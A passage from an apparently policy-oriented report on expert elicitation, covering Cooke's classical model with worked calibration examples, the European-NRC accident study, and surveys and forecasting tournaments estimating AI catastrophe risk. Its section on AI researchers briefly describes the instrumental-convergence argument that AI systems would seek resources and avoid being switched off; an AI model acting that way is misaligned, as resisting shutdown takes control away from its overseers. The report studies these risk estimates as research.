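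Analysts need many answers from the same person to tell error from bad luck. Someone who gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities should miss about two. Three or four misses could easily be chance, but ten would suggest the ranges are too narrow. Analysts can run this test by asking seed questions alongside the questions the agency cares about.

### Choosing seed questions

According to Cooke and Goossens's *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (1999), the best seed questions are forecasts in the experts' own field that come due soon after the interview. These are also the hardest to find, so analysts can instead use unpublished measurements, or questions from a neighboring field that an expert should be able to answer with an educated guess. Cooke and Goossens advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of a Polish city, because experts do no better on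 them than the public. They suggest 10 to 30 questions.

Testing experts on seed questions assumes that those who do well on them also do well on the questions of interest. Cooke and Goossens admitted that they had no direct proof of this for seed questions about past measurements in neighboring fields. They had some indirect evidence that knowing a subject helps people judge their uncertainty about it. In one experiment, teachers at a technical training institution gave better calibrated and narrower ranges than their students on technical questions, but not on general knowledge. In a six-year study of Dutch weather forecasters, forecasts for up to 12 hours ahead were much better calibrated than longer-range ones.

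Reputation is a poor substitute for testing experts' accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts agreed about who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Agencies nevertheless choose panels largely by reputation, as FDA and EPA did.

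### The classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for scoring and weighting experts. For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

The calibration score measures how probable the expert's misses would be if the expert were well calibrated. Let p be the four expected shares and s the shares that the analysts observe over N seed questions. They first calculate how far apart the two sets are:

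D = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p),

counting an empty interval as zero. They then multiply D by 2N and look up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard table of how large this number tends to get by chance. The calibration score is the probability of a result at least that large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10 percent at each end. If r is the share of that interval covered by each of the expert's four intervals, the information for the question is

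sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / r).

The analysts average each expert's information score over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

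Suppose a cautious expert and a confident one answer ten seed questions. One question asks how many valves a plant repaired last year, and the true answer is 60. The cautious expert gave percentiles of 10, 40 and 70, and the confident expert gave 90, 100 and 110. The percentiles run from 10 to 110, so the extended interval runs from 0 to 120. The cautious expert's four intervals cover 10, 30, 30 and 50 of those 120 valves, which gives an information score of

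0.05 ln(0.05/0.083) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.417) ≈ 0.40.

The same calculation gives 1.36 for the confident expert. If these are also their averages over all ten questions, the results are:

| | Expected | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
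| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2N × D | | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| Weight, without a cut-off | | 95% | 5% |

A well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the confident expert in about 1 in 70 sets of ten questions. The confident expert's information score is more than three times as high, but this cannot make up for a calibration score 60 times lower. Cooke and Goossens intended calibration to dominate so that nobody could gain weight by giving precise but wrong answers.

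Suppose the agency asks how many valves the plant will repair next year, and both experts give the same percentiles as before. If each expert's probability is spread evenly within the intervals, the cautious expert gives a 3 percent chance of more than 90 repairs, and the confident expert gives 95 percent. Equal weighting gives 49 percent, and performance weighting gives 8 percent.

With only ten seed questions, the result is sensitive to each one. If one of the true answers above the confident expert's range had fallen between the expert's median and 95th percentile, the expert's calibration score would have risen from 0.014 to 0.10. The expert's weight would have risen from 5 to 29 percent, and the chance of more than 90 repairs from 8 to 30 percent. Cooke and Goossens therefore tell analysts to remove the seed questions one at a time and check how much the combined result changes.

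They also had a political reason for the method. When experts disagree, an official who picks one of them seems to favor whoever benefits from that expert's view. If the interested parties commit to a scoring method beforehand, they cannot easily reject a result they dislike.

### The joint European and American study

After NUREG-1150, the NRC and the European Commission tested this approach on a large scale. Both had computer codes that estimate the harm from a reactor accident once radioactive material escapes, and in 1991 they began a joint study of the uncertainty in those codes. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) lists eight panels, which met between 1993 and 1996 and answered 1,920 questions. The panels had 68 experts, two of whom served twice, and covered every stage from the plume in the air, through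 soil, crops and animals, to doses and cancers.

The experts judged only quantities someone could in principle measure. For example, the plant and soil panel estimated how much strontium would end up in grain grown on contaminated soil. The organizers based the seed questions on measurements the experts had not seen. The panel on cancers and other late effects could not be scored in time, because its seed questions concerned Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and researchers were not due to publish the answers until 2001.

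The table gives the results Cooke and Goossens reported. The fourth column is a count from their individual scores. A score of 0.05 or more means the expert's answers were compatible with good calibration at the significance level statisticians commonly use.

| Subject | Experts scored | Seed questions | Experts at 0.05 or above | Calibration, performance weighting | Calibration, equal weighting |
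|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Deposition by rain | 7 | 19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Transfer to animals | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doses inside the body | 6 | 55 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Only 6 of the 47 individual scores reached 0.05. After two days of training, leading specialists mostly gave ranges that were inconsistent with the measurements. Cooke and Goossens blamed unfamiliarity with probability more than ignorance of the subject. That is plausible, but the scores make it hard to tell the two apart.

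Combining the experts' judgments greatly improved the scores. Each of the seven experts on early health effects scored 0.0001, but their equally weighted average scored 0.07, because averaging people who err in different directions covers more possibilities. Equal weighting reached 0.05 on four of the seven subjects, and performance weighting did so on six. The soil and plant panel fell short under both methods, and Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed questions did not establish confidence in its results. Without those questions, readers could not have told that panel from the better ones.

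For both dry deposition and animals, the best-scoring performance-weighted combination gave all the weight to one expert. Removing that expert lowered the calibration score only from 0.75 to 0.64 for animals, but from 0.52 to 0.05 for dry deposition. A federal agency would have trouble defending a result that depended on whether one scientist had agreed to take part.

The two commissions used equal weighting for their official distributions. Goossens and Cooke explain in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* that the project's managers did this mainly to include different modeling perspectives, and were not trying to compare weighting schemes. Equal weighting produced very wide ranges for some quantities. The 90 percent range for the speed at which iodine settles on a meadow ran from 0.0095 to 20.8 centimeters per second, a factor of about 2,200.

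### Do performance weights work on new questions?

The scores in the joint study favored performance weighting partly because the analysts tested each combination on the same questions they had used to set the weights. A larger comparison had the same problem. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) reviewed 17 years of studies that used the classical model, and performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that this comparison of 45 studies reused the seed questions and judged the winner by calibration × information, the same product that sets the weights.

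The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection early. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their honest beliefs about each quantity, and whether the method works on questions outside the set that produced the weights. Cooke and Goossens had claimed only that experts do best by reporting their true beliefs in the long run and under suitable assumptions, so an expert might still gain by misstating a particular answer. Clemen doubted that performance weighting had any significant advantage on new questions.

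He proposed leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights from the others and checking how well the combination predicted its answer. This is a fairer test than reusing the same questions, but it is biased against performance weighting. In the invented example, leaving out a question whose true answer lay above the confident expert's range raises that expert's calibration score from 0.014 to 0.063, so the expert gains influence over the question that he or she got wrong. Leaving out a question that the expert got right lowers the score to 0.0085, so the expert loses influence where it would have helped. The bias is largest when there are few seed questions.

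Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, compared Cooke's model, equal weights and relying on the best single expert. Both ways of combining experts did significantly better than the best expert alone, which supports using a panel with either weighting.

Colson and Cooke (2017) gave the main reply to Clemen in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. When they set and tested the weights on the same seed questions, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. They then set the weights with 80 percent of each study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20 percent, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weighting did better in 26 studies. If the two methods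 were equally good, a result at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

Cooke's tests are good evidence that skill on some seed questions carries over to others in the same study. They are weaker evidence about the questions agencies need answered, which may concern larger accidents or later dates than any seed question can. Cooke also designed the method he was testing, and he measured performance by the product of his own two scores. A count of wins also does not show how much better the winner was.

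The newest evidence comes from Calleo's October 2026 preprint, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. He recalculated the scores in 45 published studies, with 453 experts in total and a median of 10 seed questions per study. Of these experts, 75 percent had calibration scores below 0.05. If they had all been well calibrated, and the scores had worked as intended, only about 5 percent would have.

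Calleo argues that the usual score is too harsh because it treats the seed questions as independent. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would push all eight answers above everyone's estimates, and the score would count one surprise as eight mistakes. He estimated that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Even under the generous assumption that every study's questions carried only as much information as half that number of independent ones, about 53 percent of experts scored below 0.05 and still looked badly calibrated, down from 75 percent.

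He also compared the weighting methods on new questions, using simulated panels whose true quality he knew. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the forecasting error by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, which usually gave one or two experts nearly all the weight, the error ranged from about 6 percent lower to 1 percent higher. His corrected calibration scores did not improve the forecasts. Simulations can't show for certain how real experts behave, and the preprint has a single author, but the pattern fits the dry deposition result in the joint study. Performance weights seem to help most when they shift influence among several experts instead of selecting one.

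Equal weighting therefore remains a reasonable default for an agency, though it probably loses some accuracy. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of elicitation method, so the choice of weights is not unusual in lacking strong support. An agency that weights experts equally can still ask seed questions, and Cooke and Goossens urge it to do so because the answers show whether the panel's combined judgment deserves any confidence.

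### The dispute over false precision

All of this evidence comes from subjects on which somebody could write seed questions, and critics worry most about the subjects where nobody could. One of these critics is the American Bar Association's Section of Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice, whose *Comments on OMB's Draft 2003 Report to Congress* (2003) warned of a "false sense of precision", a phrase from OMB's own draft. The association's governing bodies had not approved the comments. The section objected to requiring probability distributions for rules above $1 billion, because unknown probabilities remain unknown however much a rule costs. It also wanted agencies to show costs and benefits across the full range of assumptions.

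The objection treats a probability as a fact about the world that an agency may or may not know. Cooke and Goossens treat it as one person's degree of belief, so an expert always has one to report. But they accept that, in the decision theory they rely on, one person's probability is as good as another's until there are observations, so they insist on testing experts. Without a test, their position explains how an expert can supply a number but gives no reason to put any weight on it.

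The seed results support the lawyers' worry about individual experts. If most specialists give ranges that measurements contradict, a single expert's 90 percent range will usually overstate the expert's knowledge. The worry is less justified for whole panels, whose averaged judgments were often acceptably accurate. Without seed questions on a subject, nobody can tell whether a panel's accuracy is closer to that of the plume panel or the soil panel.

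Morgan wants agencies to elicit judgments only from experts who can make informed predictions. He also wants agencies to do the available research and analysis first, and to use elicitation only if they will still know too little to make a timely decision. He warns that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy and cannot replace research.

People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, which makes it harder to judge whether a topic has experts who can. The Dutch weather forecasters used the same knowledge of meteorology for 12-hour and 30-hour forecasts, but their calibration was worse for the longer ones. Experts judging a reactor pipe could calculate temperatures and knew how steel behaves at each one, but experts forecasting economic growth to 2300 have never been able to check a forecast of that length against the outcome.

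Defenders of elicitation reply that leaving out an estimate of how much a rule reduces risk also assumes a value for it. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion and would lower the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per death avoided, preventing the accident is worth $100 billion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance by 2 percentage points. An official who rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that, even if no one has estimated it. The Bar Association's lawyers similarly granted that tolerating a risk because avoiding it costs too much implies a value for life, and they saw some virtue in making that value explicit.

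Their letter also cites EPA's analysis of limits on toxic discharges into the Great Lakes. EPA could put a dollar value only on the reduction in fatal cancers among sport anglers and Native American subsistence fishermen. That amount was much smaller than the cost of the rule, although EPA had described many other benefits in words. The lawyers wanted agencies to explain why unquantified benefits justified a choice that seemed wrong based on the quantified costs and benefits alone. They did not ask for experts to estimate the unquantified benefits.

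The defenders are right that an official who weighs costs against benefits cannot avoid implying a probability. But their argument does not show that a panel's figure is better than the official's own guess, and it does not apply where a statute requires protection regardless of cost. An agency can also publish the break-even figure without any elicitation. If a panel's answers then range from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, the 2-point break-even lies inside that range, and the agency should report that the experts do not settle the question. A single average would hide this and give the kind of false precision that the lawyers feared.

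### The federal cases compared

Only two of the federal projects below asked seed questions whose scores could affect the experts' weights, and only the climate project used those scores in its main results. The elicitations that later evidence has tested most thoroughly also started with the most data, so their record is a weak guide to the accuracy of panels that had almost no data.

| Case | Quantity asked | Nearness to data | Seed questions | Spread among experts | Later check | Part in the decision |
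|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150, 1990 | 28 inputs, such as whether a pipe bursts before the reactor vessel fails | Small experiments and computer codes | Training test only | Average pipe-burst probabilities from 0.65 to 0.87 | Later experiments and simulations broadly agreed on some questions | Background for staff, plant examinations and cost-benefit work |
| Eastern earthquake hazard, 1989 | Earthquake sources and ground motion | Few large earthquakes on record | No | One expert could dominate Livermore's mean | No direct check; Livermore later revised its estimates | Evidence for decisions on reactor sites |
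| Joint European and NRC study, 1993 to 1996 | 1,920 quantities, from plume width to cancer deaths | Tracer experiments, Chernobyl and atomic-bomb survivors | Yes, but equal weights in the official results | Combined ranges from a factor of 2 to more than 1,000 | Seed questions only | Inputs to analyses of accident codes |
| Fine particles, 2006 | Percentage change in deaths per 1 µg/m³ | Two large cohort studies | No | Medians from 0.7 to 2.0 percent | Later studies near 0.8 percent, inside 11 of 12 ranges | Shown beside the main estimate; the law barred EPA from considering costs |
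| Reactor pipe breaks, 2008 | Yearly frequency of breaks of six sizes | Operating record for small breaks, none for the largest | No | Several orders of magnitude for some sizes | None for the largest pipes | Helped set the break size in a proposed rule that the NRC dropped |
| Nicotine limit, 2018 | Shares of smokers who would quit or switch | Trials whose volunteers could still buy ordinary cigarettes | Practice questions only, in 2015 | First-year quitting medians from 6.5 to 60 percent | None unless a limit takes effect | Main source of the proposed rule's estimated benefits |
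| Growth and emissions, 2021 | Income and emissions up to 2300 | Past growth; no precedent for future climate policy | Yes, used for weights | Wider for later dates | None before 2050 | Inputs to EPA's cost per ton, which federal rules no longer use |

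## Surveys and tournaments that put a number on AI catastrophe

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 10 percent. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from surveys like this one or from forecasting tournaments, where people type their numbers into a website, and few come from the long interviews that the NRC and EPA used. The studies also define catastrophe very differently, from a financial loss of $100 billion to the death of nearly everyone, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

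### The surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) surveyed several groups of specialists about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents saw about a one in three chance that such machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 24 percent, while a group of the most cited AI researchers put it at 8 percent.

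AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It invited authors from two leading conferences in the first two rounds and from six conferences and journals in the later ones.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

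The 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. Since 2022, respondents have also estimated the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results of the December 2024 round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake.

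The extinction question would fail the clairvoyance test, because "severe disempowerment" has no fixed meaning. Suppose in 2150 people are healthy and rich, but machines make every important decision and nobody can take the power back. One respondent would call that severe disempowerment and another would not, so they could give different probabilities even if they agreed about what will happen.

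AI Impacts checks for this sort of problem by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question. These are the 2023 results, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024):

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
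| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers in the last row are inconsistent with those in the first. Extinction caused by losing control of an AI system is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A regulator who wanted a probability for loss of control would have to choose between the answer to that question and the lower answer to the broader one.

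The medians can also exaggerate small shifts in opinion, because respondents favor round numbers. If slightly fewer than half give a probability of at least 10 percent, the median can be 5 percent, and if slightly more than half do, it jumps to 10. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 percent did so across the three wordings together. The median for the general question therefore doubled between the two surveys, while its mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Opinion moved toward greater concern, but much less than the doubling suggests.

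IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 median of 5 percent as the mean. In a cost-benefit analysis, that mistake would understate the risk by more than two thirds. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90 percent of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 2024 quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

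Wording matters even more for dates. In 2024 the researchers gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. In earlier rounds, AI Impacts had also found that answers depend on whether it asks for the probability by a given year or the year by which a given probability is reached. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the question texts, which have stayed nearly identical since 2016, so changes over time are easier to trust than any single survey's estimate.

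### Who answers, and what they know

The survey drew a lot of criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common suspicion is that worried people are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that most respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. The most persuasive point is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so an excess of people who were already worried can't have produced the result.

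That deals with one kind of bias, but it doesn't show what the other 85 or 90 percent of invited researchers would have said. If those who ignored the 2024 invitation were half as likely as respondents to give a probability of 10 percent or more, only about 28 percent of everyone invited would give such an answer, compared with 51 percent of respondents, and the median would be below 10 percent. There is no particular reason to think the difference is that large, and some bias may have lowered the survey's figures instead. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less.

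Self-selection can matter a great deal when organizers do less to prevent it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question and requested a 90 percent interval and a short explanation from each. The models' training data probably included accounts of the surveys, so their agreement with the surveyed researchers is poor evidence that either group is right.

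Respondents get no briefing, and many may never have studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This pattern could be because learning the arguments makes people worried or because worried people seek them out. A briefing book like the one EPA gave its fine-particle experts would help separate these explanations.

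Well-known researchers also announce personal figures, often called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists several, from about zero for Yann LeCun, through roughly 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, to nearly 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. In September 2026 the head of a safety team at Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*. These people know the subject well, but nobody asked them all the same question, and each chose what to count as doom.

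### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers by recruiting about 170 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts on 59 questions alone, discussed the questions online with others of their own type, and later debated them with the other type. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

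| Event by 2100 | Median, AI experts | Median, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

These definitions are much better than "severe disempowerment" because anyone could count the survivors. It might still be hard to say whether AI had caused a war that killed the others.

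Forecasters can't be paid for accurate forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money if it happened. For questions about the distant future, the institute instead rewarded participants for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to think hard about opposing views, but it also rewards them when everyone makes the same mistake.

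The debates barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. FRI later tried again, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics reading and discussing the question for several weeks. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. Most of the disagreement seemed to come from different general views of how the world works, such as how quickly societies change, and no single fact about AI would have settled it.

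The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight, so it matters a lot which group a writer quotes. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for one of its scenarios, while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as about 3 percent.

The tournament also included near-term questions, which serve as a rough equivalent of seed questions. FRI checked the forecasts in 2025 and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. The experts were less wrong, which is a reason to favor their forecasts of how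 fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether better AI would kill people, the point on which the groups disagree most.

### A standing panel of forecasters

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it will run for three years and compare experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Most of the questions concern the next few years, so FRI can score the answers.

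Early scores repeat the tournament's pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The panel also disagrees widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

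FRI initially misreported what one LEAP question measured. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked participants what percentage of the panel would pick each one in 2030 as closest to reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which FRI first reported as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that FRI corrected the report after a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

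The share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common verdict. An expert who is sure that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" and 60 percent will choose "moderate" should answer 23 percent, but would see almost no chance of "rapid" being the most common verdict. An agency that copied the original sentence into a regulatory analysis would have used a forecast of an opinion poll as the probability of an event.

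In late spring 2026 the institute asked directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, the same death toll as in the tournament. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best attempt at an answer it knew of. Bloomberg's summary was that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain disturbingly high.

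### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that two groups at MIT ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, including disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, by spreading probability over five levels of severity. They judged that if things continue as they are, 18 of the 24 risks are each more than 10 percent likely to produce a catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10 percent.

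Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or, as IDM adds, civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At $10 million per death, a common federal value, a million deaths are valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Someone who expects one very expensive cyberattack can therefore give the same answer as someone who expects a million deaths.

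Nor is it clear how to add the risks up. If all 18 had exactly a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85 percent.

If one event would set off all 18 categories of risk, the chance would be 10 percent. The categories overlap, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities." The study was meant to rank risks, and it seems better suited to that than to supplying a probability for a rule.

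### Narrower questions about epidemics and cyberattacks

Some recent projects elicit quantities that an agency could put into a model. In 2025 FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter controls on AI models also in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

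This form suits a regulatory impact analysis, because it gives the risk with and without a policy. Taking the medians at face value, the safeguards lower the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points, and

0.011 × 100,000 = 1,100 expected deaths a year,

or more if the epidemic is larger than the minimum. At $10 million per death that is $11 billion a year. The sum is only a rough guide, since the difference between two medians need not be the median of the experts' own differences. A rule that imposed only one of the safeguards could claim only part of the benefit.

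Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in the spring of 2025, before the study came out. Asking a conditional question proved useful because the experts' 1.5 percent estimate of the danger was a separate judgment, and it was still usable after their forecast of the timing turned out to be wrong.

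SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to connect test scores to harm in cybersecurity. In a 2025 pilot, experts looked at tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, and estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a step in a real attack with the help of a model that could solve those tasks. The researchers called the method promising and listed improvements it needed. They later modeled nine kinds of attack, each divided into steps, and used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage they do.

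The division into steps resembles NUREG-1150 and has a similar weakness, because the result depends on whether the analysts have thought of the important attacks. Benchmarks add another weakness. Once models solve every task, a better model gets the same score, so the experts' mapping from scores to risk gives it the same risk estimate. SaferAI also used language models to simulate some of its experts. This makes the exercise easier to repeat, but the simulated experts may share errors with one another and with the systems they are judging.

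### The RAND assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) did the work through a research center it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

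Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. That definition is reasonably clear, but the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events serious enough to "significantly harm" human civilization or set it back, without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. Two analysts could accept this definition and disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic met it.

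Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. RAND therefore examined how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the breakdown of government and infrastructure, and the disempowerment of humanity. It treated the size and timing of the risk as uncertain and did not run a formal elicitation to produce one probability of AI catastrophe. RAND judged that the combined risk from the six hazards it assessed, including AI, had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the following decade.

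This was a sensible response to the evidence. Officials can use the resulting list of ways AI could cause harm to decide what to study or watch, but they can't use it to estimate how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. Congress had not asked for such an estimate.

### Which of these are elicitations

The table shows how each source compares with the five elements that EPA's task force on elicitation required. "Partly" under encoding means participants entered probabilities under instructions, but no interviewer tested their answers.

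| Source | Precise question | Protocol | Shared evidence | Formal encoding | Numerical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Personal p(doom) figures | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| LEAP | Varies by question | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| MIT Delphi study | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
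| FRI epidemic study, 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| SaferAI benchmark pilot | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| RAND assessment | No | No | Literature review | No | Not for AI as a whole |

Some of these entries are debatable. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, which is more care than most surveys take, but it gave respondents no training against overconfidence. The tournament's participants shared much evidence in their debates, but they had no common body of evidence that neutral analysts had chosen to represent every credible position. A lenient reader might accept the tournament and the epidemic study as elicitations, because EPA's definition does not require an interviewer.

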